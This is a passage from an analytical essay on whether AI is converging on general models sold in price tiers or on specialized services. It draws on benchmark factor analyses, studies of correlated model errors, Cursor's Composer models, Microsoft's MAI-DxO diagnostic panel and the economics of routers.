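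### Common ancestry and shared faults

Barnett concluded that most important AI systems will descend from a few general models, and that a fault in one of these could spread to everything built on it. He thought that having fewer developers to control might loosely offset this danger. A commenter was more worried, because dependence on a few base models makes failures coincide. Engineers can tolerate faulty components by using several at once, but only if the components tend to fail at different times.

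In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that language models share many errors, and that having the same architecture or developer explains only some of this. They examined 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer added about 7. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared architecture and developer.

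*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect of lineage in small models from four families. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between models from different families. By the paper's formula, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten models with the lower correlation to about 2.2. Copies are an extreme case. Two models that different companies tuned from the same base would presumably have a correlation between 0.40 and 0.68.

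For larger commercial models, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three developers' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, though some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds the more basic caution that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement to expect from independent models. Even models with nothing in common will tend to fail together on hard questions.

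Barnett was probably right to expect models to share faults, but the shared faults don't show that a few ancestor models are responsible. For a company with a router, adding a rival's model to the pool may provide less of a backup than it appears to.

### Whether adaptation stays cheap

The shared-cost argument holds only if *a* stays small, and the coding tool Cursor is a possible counterexample. Cursor built its Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 models on Kimi K2.5, an open general model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor says its own additional training made up 85% of the total for Composer 2.5.

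If Barnett's trillion dollars were split in that proportion, the general model would cost $150 billion and each adaptation $850 billion. Ten tasks would then cost $8.65 trillion, a saving of about 14% over training from scratch, compared with about 90% in his original example.

But these percentages depend heavily on the size of the base. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the company and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, were training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total computing. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* gives a range of ten to twenty times. The extra training for Composer 2.5 would then equal only about 4 to 9% of the computing for the new model. Adapting a model can take a lot of computing relative to a modest base and still need only a small fraction of what it takes to build a leading general model.

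The Decoder reports that the new model was also meant to work beyond coding. Cursor joined a much larger company, SpaceX, to get the computing it needed. SpaceX completed the purchase in August 2026, and Cursor (2026) said this would give it access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips. Both developments fit Barnett's account, although SpaceX already had its own general model, Grok, and may have had other reasons to want a broad one. When SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it trained alongside Cursor and aimed at coding and agentic work, Musk called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Opus was until recently Anthropic's top model family, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Musk was ranking the model by price and ability, even though its intended use was fairly specialized.

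### Whether learning transfers

The argument also requires that training on some tasks improve performance on others. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Barnett himself later wrote, with Besiroglu and Erdil in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), that abilities learned this way on narrow tasks generalize poorly and deteriorate quickly outside the situations seen in training. They expected developers to solve this by training on thousands of varied environments, with tasks that would take people about 10,000 years in total. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, was trained on about six years' worth. Their company, Mechanize, works on such environments, so it has an interest in the forecast.

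Other findings are mixed. *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (2025) describes an agent that learned to use a code interpreter only on mathematics problems, then used it effectively in other fields. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) cites a comparison in which reinforcement learning preserved more general ability than fine-tuning on example answers. But a review, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), concludes that the domain heavily limits transfer, and that subjects sparse in the original training data, such as abstract logic, benefit little. It attributes this to reinforcement learning mostly drawing out and refining knowledge the model already has. If so, a shared general model would be more valuable in subjects its training data cover well, and there would be more need for separate training in the rest.

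How much this matters depends partly on how developers divide their budgets. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning should take a larger share as total computing grows. The extra spending belongs in *F* and strengthens the case for sharing if what a model learns in that stage helps across many tasks, but if each skill needs its own training, it belongs in *a* and makes specialist models more attractive.

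### What would count against it

One of Barnett's critics argued in the comments that millions of different fine-tuned versions of the largest models, owned by different companies, would somewhat resemble what Drexler forecast. In 2023 the critic saw this happening only among smaller models such as Llama. If it happened among the largest models, it would be evidence against the claim that general models have become price tiers. It would not refute Barnett's cost argument, because every version would still have started from a shared base. That argument would fail only if developers found it worthwhile to train models from scratch for single tasks, or if adaptation became so expensive that sharing a base saved little.

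The price-tier reading is easier to refute. It would be much weaker if companies regularly paid for long training on one kind of work, got models that beat general models with similar running costs at that work but not at other work, and still preferred them after the next general models came out. Cursor paid for that kind of training for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, then began work on a broader model.

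## The case that general models are turning into specialized services

In 2023 Drexler reviewed how his 2019 report had held up against large language models. "I had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services," he wrote, and he conceded that one general technology could supply translation, summaries, medical answers and computer code. He still thought his model of AI development fitted the facts well, because developers adapt general models to particular tasks with further training or with instructions that set the context. He summed this up as "Generality facilitates specialization." The adapted versions perform better, cost less and behave more reliably.

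This changes the forecast more than it may seem to. In 2019 he had expected systems for very different tasks to be substantially distinct, but in 2023 he allowed that they could be one model in different roles. He also wrote that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut a related argument, that packing every ability into one agent makes it needlessly complex. However, one section of the 2019 report had already urged readers to focus on services and not on how developers implement them, so his framework always allowed for a service that runs on a general model.

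Drexler also made a new forecast that the best general-purpose language models would very likely use several models, even for language tasks. ChatGPT worked this way while it had its router. But the models behind the router differed mainly in how long they reasoned, so the forecast's success is weak evidence for specialization.

### Four levels of specialization

Whether general models are turning into specialized services depends a good deal on which part of a system has to be specialized. A developer can specialize any of four parts.

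| Level | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Trains a model at length on one domain or kind of task | Cursor's Composer 2.5, for coding |
| Light tuning | Trains an existing model briefly on examples of one task | A small model tuned to fill in one company's forms |
| Instructions with tools | Writes prompts and connects software, and leaves the weights alone | Microsoft's MAI-DxO, for medical diagnosis |
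| Finished product | Sells help with one bounded kind of task, whatever model does the work | A translation app that calls a general model |

Of the four levels, only long training and light tuning produce specialist models. The difference between the two is one of degree, and even Composer 2.5 began as a general model. A system at any level can still be an AI service, so two people can look at the same translation app and disagree about whether Drexler was right, depending on whether they see a bounded service or a general model labeled as a translator.

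Whether a model is specialized through training or through instructions also matters for safety. Long training for one job can give a small model the narrow range of abilities that Drexler's safety case partly relied on. Instructions can only direct a general model away from its other abilities, and someone who gets around the instructions can still use them.

### A diagnostic system that runs on general models

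Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) shows that a service can be highly specialized at one level and not at all at another. *Science* published a study of it on October 22, 2026, and Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the design. It turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what the system asks for. Each test adds to a running bill, so ordering every test is expensive.

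MAI-DxO prompts one language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks the tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel debates before each step. Microsoft built this with prompts and surrounding software, without changing the model's weights. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) reports that one underlying model also plays all five doctors in the *Science* version.

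The underlying models are general. Nori and colleagues developed the system mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and reported their main results with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. According to Antipov's *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026), the main tests published in *Science* used GPT-5. Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026) reports that Microsoft also tried models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and got its best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

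| | Correct diagnoses, same 304 cases |
|---|---|
| o3 alone (2025 paper) | 78.6% |
| o3 with MAI-DxO (2025 paper) | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 alone (*Science*) | 78.9% |
| GPT-5 with MAI-DxO (*Science*) | 83.2% |
| Physicians with reference materials (*Science*) | 36.1% |

GPT-5 with the panel beat the physicians by 47.1 percentage points, and GPT-5 alone beat them by 42.8, so about nine-tenths of the lead came from the general model. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of both versions, because the physicians were generalists working alone and hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or teams.

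The panel helped weaker models more. It raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across several companies' models, but the 3.3-point gain with o3 was not statistically significant. The larger benefit with o3 was a drop in the average cost per case from $7,850 to $4,735. Changing the general model could affect accuracy far more than adding the panel. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 49.3% without the panel, about 29 points below o3.

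A case described by 凤凰网 suggests what the panel adds. A patient had weak legs, frequent falls, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. The panel connected the bleeding gums with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. Presumably GPT-5 already had the relevant medical knowledge, since the same model played the panel, but the instructions changed how it used that knowledge.

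The five roles on Microsoft's panel only partly fit Drexler's account of the division of labor, in which specialists know different things. The roles divide the reasoning into jobs, but all of them draw on the same medical knowledge, and none is a cardiologist or an oncologist. Nori and colleagues argue that doctors specialize because medicine is too vast for one person to master, and that the leading models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. If so, a main reason for dividing knowledge among people does not apply to these models, although giving one role the job of disagreeing still has some benefit.

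MAI-DxO is therefore good evidence that a general model can support a specialized service, but it is not evidence for specialist models. Other medical projects do specialize the weights. *DxDirector* presents a small model trained to conduct a diagnosis from a vague first complaint, which is much the same task as MAI-DxO's. Microsoft is also working with the Mayo Clinic on a leading-edge model "designed specifically for healthcare", according to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*. Microsoft evidently expects such a model to provide something that prompts and tools cannot, though the Mayo Clinic's reputation may be part of the reason for the project.

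### The cost argument for small specialists

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, makes the most developed economic case for specialist models. Agents are programs that use language models to carry out tasks in several steps. Most send every step to one large general model, but many steps are narrow and repetitive, such as extracting a date from an email or writing a command in a fixed format. The paper argues that an agent's long prompts confine a broadly skilled model to a small part of what it can do, so a small model tuned for that part should be enough.

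A small model here means one that can run on an ordinary consumer device and respond fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant roughly fewer than 10 billion parameters. According to the paper, running a model with 7 billion parameters costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. Tuning the small model takes only a few hours on a graphics chip. Tuning can also make the agent more dependable, because software that reads a model's output usually expects a single format, and a model trained on only that format is less likely to use another.

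To convert an existing agent to small models, a developer would first log its calls to the large model and strip out private data. Software then groups similar calls into candidate tasks. The developer picks a small model for each task, tunes it on roughly 10,000 to 100,000 of the logged examples, and repeats the process as usage changes. The general model thus produces the training data for the specialized models that replace it.

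The paper estimates the share of calls that suitably specialized small models could take over in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. These estimates are judgments about what each agent does, and the paper describes no experiment that replaced the calls.

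If all of MetaGPT's calls cost the same, replacing 60% of them with calls that cost a tenth as much would reduce the bill to 0.4 + 0.6/10, or 46% of the original. At a thirtieth of the cost, the bill would be 42%. Most of the remaining bill is for the large model, so making the small ones even cheaper would save little. The real saving might well be smaller than this estimate, because the calls that are easiest to replace are likely to be short ones that were already cheap.

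However, this saving comes from the small model's size, and an untuned small general model would be just as cheap to run. The argument supports specialist models only to the extent that tuning lets a small model take over calls it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that an untuned small model could handle 50% of MetaGPT's calls and tuning raised this to 60%. Most of the benefit would then come from choosing a lower price tier. The paper's estimates don't separate the effect of tuning from that of size, and neither does its suggestion that agents use models of different sizes for operations of different complexity. A survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), likewise recommends using small models by default and reserving large ones for the hardest cases, which divides the work by difficulty whether or not the small models are tuned.

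The NVIDIA paper considers the objection that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task, because it understands language and the world better. It replies that studies of scale hold a model's architecture fixed and leave out tuning, and that a small model is cheap enough to run that it can be given longer to reason. It also replies that agents break problems into steps so simple that broad understanding adds little. This last reply is plausible for form-filling, but it assumes that the problem has already been divided correctly, and in many agents a large general model does the dividing.

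The paper takes another objection more seriously: central services can run large models cheaply because they keep their machines busy. It accepts this view as valid but says the matter is unsettled. The effect could cancel a specialist's whole cost advantage. Suppose a specialist costs a twentieth as much per request as a large model when both run at full capacity. If the specialist's machine is busy only 5% of the time, its cost per request rises twentyfold, to the same level as a large model still at full capacity. Better scheduling software can fill some of the idle time, and the paper expects it to. Still, the objection favors small general models over small specialists, since many customers with different tasks can keep the same general model busy.

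### Routers as a filtered sample

If companies did adopt small specialized models on a large scale, data on router use might not show it. A router is useful when nobody knows what the next request will be and every model in its pool can accept that request in the same form. Agents often meet neither condition. For example, a developer writing code to extract dates from emails already knows the task, and can have that step call a date-extraction model directly, without a router.

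Microsoft AI lists its own specialized models on the site where it published *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). They include models for transcription, speech and images, along with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a coding model built into the programming tools GitHub Copilot and VS Code. None of them is among the 43 models in the pool of Microsoft's Foundry router, which all come from other developers. A transcription model takes sound as input, so it could hardly share a pool with models that answer text. The coding model could in principle be in the pool, but its users are already inside a coding tool, so Microsoft doesn't need to work out that they want code.

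A router's log could be misleading because it omits calls that bypass the router. For example, a hypothetical company might make a million calls to AI models each month. Its call center sends 500,000 straight to a transcription model, its programmers' tools send 300,000 straight to a coding model, and a chat window sends 200,000 to a router that chooses among general models. The router's log would contain only general models, although specialized models handle 80% of the company's calls.

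Probability gives a way to measure how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose there are only two views. On the price-tier view, general models of various sizes do most AI work. On the services view, specialist models do most of it. Let the probability that a typical router's pool consists of price tiers be 0.9 if the price-tier view is right. Because of the filtering, let it still be 0.7 if the services view is right. Both numbers are invented. Someone who starts with even odds and then learns that a pool is tiered should now give the price-tier view a probability of

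(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 56%.

The observation has barely moved them from 50%. Without filtering, a tiered pool might have a probability of only, say, 0.2 under the services view, and the same calculation would give 82%.

Tiered pools from several routers are not independent evidence, because the same filter keeps specialists out of all of them. Five independent pools would raise the probability of the price-tier view to about 78%, but in the extreme case the other four add nothing to the first. Finding a pool of specialists would be more informative. On these numbers, such a pool has a probability of 0.3 on the services view and 0.1 on the price-tier view, so finding one would raise the probability of the services view from 50% to 75%.

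However, the objection is strongest for sound, images and tasks that a developer knows in advance, and much weaker for a general chat service, where requests for code, legal advice and translation all arrive as text through the same window. Such a service can include specialist text models, as HuggingChat's Omni did at its launch. If the operator could easily include specialists but leaves them out, 0.7 is probably too high. HuggingChat's later decision to send most text to one general model should therefore count as stronger evidence than Amazon's router, which by design compares only two models from the same family.

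Filtering weakens the evidence for price tiers but provides none for specialists. Evidence for specialists would have to come from counts of calls or spending across whole companies, including the calls that developers send directly to a model without a router.

### Which versions of the prediction could fail

A critic can reply that counting specialization at any of four levels makes Drexler's prediction too easy to satisfy. Even if no specialist weights appear, someone can cite a specialized prompt or app as confirmation. Barnett is willing to call GPT-4 a bounded service, and on that reading even a model that attempts almost anything confirms the forecast. The slogan that general models make specialization easier has a similar weakness, since it could be true even if few people specialized them.

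The reply works against a prediction that specialization at any level would satisfy, but not against predictions that name a level, because each of those rules out some outcomes.

The version about trained weights is the boldest and the closest to what Drexler expected in 2019. It would be wrong if general models that cost no more to run matched specialists on the specialists' own tasks, and developers therefore stopped paying for long specialized training. Direct tests of specialist models against general ones are better evidence about this version than any router is.

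The NVIDIA paper's procedure suggests a way to test the light-tuning version of this case. A developer who has logged an agent's calls can run them through a small model before and after tuning. If the untuned model does nearly as well on most of them, the tuned models are a cheap price tier rather than task specialists. This version of the case would also fail if companies kept discarding their tuned models whenever a new general model came out.

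MAI-DxO makes the version of this case about instructions and tools easy to check with each new model. That version would fail for diagnosis if a plain request to the general model became as accurate as the panel without more spending on medical tests. This has not happened so far. The panel improved accuracy by 3.3 points with o3 and 4.3 with GPT-5, although Microsoft may have changed more than the model between the two studies. Calling this a general pattern would require similar results in other fields.

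The version of the prediction about finished products is the hardest to refute, since companies will probably always sell software for particular jobs. It could still fail if people came to hand most of their work to one agent with an open-ended remit, the outcome Drexler was arguing against. The requirement that a service's task be bounded matters here, because it excludes ChatGPT's main chat window. When people switch from a translation app or a coding assistant to a general chat window for the same work, that is evidence against this version.

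## Whether models differ on one scale of ability or several

If models form price tiers, they should rank in almost the same order on every test, and one number per model should predict most of its scores. Task specialties require at least two numbers per model, perhaps one for code and one for law. But needing two numbers doesn't guarantee specialties, because one model could score highest on both.

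### One large component

A common way to count the scales is principal component analysis. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, or standard test. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much as possible of the variation among models. The second captures as much as possible of what remains while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If all the scores depended on one ability, the first component would account for nearly all the variation except noise.

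Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the results behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. The first component captured about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it, so a model that does well on graduate-level science questions also tends to do well at fixing software.

The second component was barely larger than random numbers in a table of the same shape would produce. It gave positive weights to agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out long tasks such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognized this pattern as typical of Claude models. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The lowest five included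 both GPT-5 and the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini, so the component does not simply separate models by price.

Epoch has since tracked the same pattern with separate indexes for mathematics and software. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model scoring 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a typical model rated 160 overall. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored higher on software than overall. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their overall scores, a small gap on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Routing rules based on such a weakness could become outdated within a few releases.

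The index itself assumes a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predict the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

σ(*α*_b (*C*_m − *D*_b)),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, *α* how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, this explained 71% of the variation on average. Some of the misses followed company lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models fell short on a benchmark that uses images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things.

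### How often two models change places

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* also compares the order of models on different benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

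If scores follow a bell curve, two models picked at random swap order between benchmarks about one time in four at a rank correlation of 0.68, and about one time in five at 0.79. Most of the swaps between a coding test and a mathematics test would therefore also happen between two coding tests, so a router that knew only the subject of a request could not exploit them.

The evidence for a single scale is even stronger in a larger sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Factor analysis is related to principal component analysis and is used to look for hidden causes of the scores. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and all ten benchmarks were closely tied to it.

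Haznitrama and colleagues partly blame the benchmarks for this, because many of them measure the same thing. They also gave models a visual puzzle test in which the model works out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on that test barely correlated with the average of standard benchmarks (0.09), although scores on their full set of tests correlated with that average at 0.86. Both figures come from at most ten models. Still, popular benchmarks can only reveal differences in the abilities they test, and a company's own workload may depend on others.

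### Four axes instead of one

In September 2026, researchers extended Epoch's index from one ability to four. Each benchmark weights the four differently, so a model's strength in one can make up for weakness in another. They named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests).

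The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fitting better than a single-axis version did, by about 1,000 points on the study's measure of predictive accuracy, with an uncertainty of 33. This is the best statistical evidence that models differ on several scales of ability, but it is less relevant to routing than it seems.

The test-takers include nine levels of human ability, from an average person to a committee of experts. Most people find the abstract puzzles easy and do little better than chance on expert science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single axis cannot fit both patterns, so some of the gain from adding axes must come from distinguishing people from models, which a router does not need to do. A version fitted to models alone would better show whether a pool contains specialties.

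The data are also sparse, with only 6% of the table filled and about six scores for the average test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs settled on two different sets of axes. The researchers had to assume that experts do at least as well as average people on every skill, and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human levels and 18 older or smaller models differently. These assumptions affect what the axes mean more than how well they predict. They account for only about 107 points of the gain in prediction, so they don't explain why four axes predict better.

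The legacy axis is also weak because the benchmarks that define it most purely have no results for models released after mid-2024. A model's position on the axis may therefore reflect its age more than any skill a buyer could use.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch describes two kinds of world in which one scale could explain most of the differences among models. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers fund work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

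A small example shows why the scores look alike in both worlds. Three developers have budgets of 2, 4 and 8 units, and each spends half on mathematics and half on code. In the contingent world, skill in a subject depends only on the money spent on it, so the developers reach levels of 1, 2 and 4 in both subjects. The two skills are perfectly correlated, although work on one does nothing for the other. In the deep world, the total budget determines both skills, so they are again perfectly correlated.

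The contingent and deep worlds differ in what happens when a developer changes its priorities. If the largest developer moves 3 of its 4 units from mathematics to code, its model in the contingent world rises to 7 in code and falls to 1 in mathematics, level with the smallest developer's, while in the deep world its scores stay the same. Epoch counts the Claude component as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries may be stronger evidence, but they might spend the money even if the training generalizes well.

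Past AI systems include examples of both specialized and general ability. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at go, could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, overtook specialized systems on many language tasks just by learning to predict text from the web. A decisive test would check whether scores still followed general ability on an unusual benchmark that no model had trained for. Epoch points out that outsiders can't identify such a benchmark, because they don't know what the models were trained on.

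A buyer choosing a model today may be unable to tell a deep world from a contingent one, because both produce price tiers if every developer divides its spending in similar proportions. The two worlds differ in what else developers could sell. In a deep world, long training on code would also improve legal work, so task specialties could hardly exist. In a contingent world, price tiers would reflect how developers choose to spend. A developer could instead skip the skills its customers don't need and spend the savings on one they do. The single fixed cost in Barnett's argument for general models would then be partly a bundle of separate costs, and a general model would be economical mainly because many customers share them.

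### Mixing old and new models, large and small

The correlations also depend on which models are in the table. Here are invented scores for two older models and two newer ones.

| Model | Code | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Older A | 20% | 30% |
| Older B | 30% | 20% |
| Newer A | 80% | 90% |
| Newer B | 90% | 80% |

Across all four models, the correlation between code and law performance is about 0.95, which suggests a single scale of ability. Within each generation it is −1, because the model that is better at code is worse at law. A buyer choosing between the two newer models is therefore choosing only between specialties, but the correlation doesn't show this when the older models are included.

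Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. When Krakauer removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicts, the figure fell to 77%. On four benchmarks, it was 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. With so few models, the lower figure is weak evidence that general ability is splitting into separate abilities.

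High percentages are also easier to reach with few benchmarks. If *K* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation (*r*) of 0.7, the first principal component explains 76% of the variance across five benchmarks and 71% across 39. Because the share depends on the number of benchmarks, Krakauer's 77% and Epoch's "about half" don't measure quite the same thing.

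Krakauer also looked for specialization underneath the first component. Once he removed it, most pairs of benchmarks became negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. The average would have to be about −0.25 even if no model specialized, because removing what five scores have in common leaves remainders that nearly cancel out. The way the benchmarks grouped is more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science questions stayed positively correlated, as did simple arithmetic problems and short programming tasks, while simple arithmetic and advanced science were strongly negatively correlated. That could reflect a real trade-off, though with 19 models it is only suggestive.

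Size has a similar effect to age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, falling to 0.48 after he controlled for each model's number of parameters. He argues that the general factor in such data is largely a stand-in for size. In his simplest analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks share, while in his preferred analysis the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. However, he got nearly the same split without including size when he put the scores on an S-shaped scale like the one in Epoch's index. The split therefore seems to come from the change of scale, with little added by controlling for size.

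Controlling for model size makes sense only when comparing models that cost about the same to run. Price tiers consist of large and small models at different prices, so removing the effect of size removes much of the difference between tiers. Kearns's 0.48 suggests that even among models with similar running costs, a model that is better at one task is usually better at others. Controlling for age is easier to justify, because few buyers are choosing between a model from 2019 and one from 2025.

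### Whether rival companies' models make the same mistakes

Benchmark averages can hide differences between models. Two models that each score 80% might miss the same questions or entirely different ones, and a router can gain from having both only if their mistakes differ.

Different models make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models on a second leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Difficulty alone would explain why models miss the same questions, but not why they so often choose the same wrong answer. This agreement suggests shared misconceptions, perhaps from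 similar training data.

Which company made a model is also a poor predictor of whether its errors will differ from another model's. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared models as judges of factual claims. A Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. If each company's models had their own specialties, we would expect the two Qwen models to make more similar errors. Similar ability seems to matter more here than a shared developer, which fits a single scale.

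In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to find models that fail on different questions. They compared the structure of 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts, using data compression to measure how much each pair of models' texts had in common. They then had groups of five models with unusually different answers vote on benchmark questions. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for other groups of similar ability. The gain is real but small, and Tieman and Markou attribute its small size partly to how similar the models are, even though they come from 20 providers.

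Other results are less discouraging. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of different models used as judges had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two versions of one model whose training differed only in its random starting point. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs from different models fail together less often than programs from the same model, but no group of its twelve models beat the best single model by voting.

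However, voting is a harsher test than routing because most of the voters have to be right, while a router needs only one model to be right, provided it can tell beforehand which one. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The overlap in errors between two companies' models also varies by task. Claude and Gemini made closely correlated forecasting errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on 62 questions and found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors, while every pair among eight other models exceeded 0.85. A company that uses Claude for forecasting might therefore gain little from adding Gemini, while one with a different workload might gain a lot.

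## Whether choosing by task gains more than choosing by difficulty

Choosing by difficulty can save a lot of money, but a router can beat the strongest model in a pool only if the models are good at different things. To measure how much a router could gain from these differences, researchers run every model on the same questions, then calculate what different ways of choosing would have scored.

### Splitting the routing gap

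Let *Y*ᵢₘ be 1 if model *m* answers question *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For *N* questions, the accuracy of the oracle, the imaginary router that sees the results in advance, is

*A*(oracle) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxₘ *Y*ᵢₘ,

and the accuracy of the best single model is

*A*(best) = maxₘ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *Y*ᵢₘ.

The oracle picks the best model for each question, and its score is the average over all questions. The routing gap is the difference between that score and the score of the single model with the highest average.

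Now sort the questions into task types. If type *t* contains *N*ₜ questions and model *m* gets a share *a*ₜₘ of them right, then giving each type its own best model scores

*A*(task) = Σₜ (*N*ₜ/*N*) maxₘ *a*ₜₘ.

This lies between the other two, so it splits the gap in two:

*A*(oracle) − *A*(best) = [*A*(task) − *A*(best)] + [*A*(oracle) − *A*(task)].

The first bracket is the gain from choosing by task. The second is the remaining gain, which exists because different models succeed on different questions of the same type. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) proves more generally that the information a router has about a request before it chooses sets a ceiling on its accuracy, and that this ceiling can be far below the oracle's accuracy. For a router that knows only the task type, the ceiling is *A*(task).

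Part of the gap is noise. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may get a question right once and wrong the next time, and the oracle score counts a question as correct if any model happened to get it right. Suppose a pool holds two copies of one model, and each copy has an independent 80% chance of answering any question correctly. At least one copy will be right on 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the questions, so the routing gap is 16 points even though the models are identical. This luck mostly adds to the second bracket, because it averages out over many questions. With only a few questions of each type, some of it adds to the first bracket too.

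### Fourteen models and 294 questions

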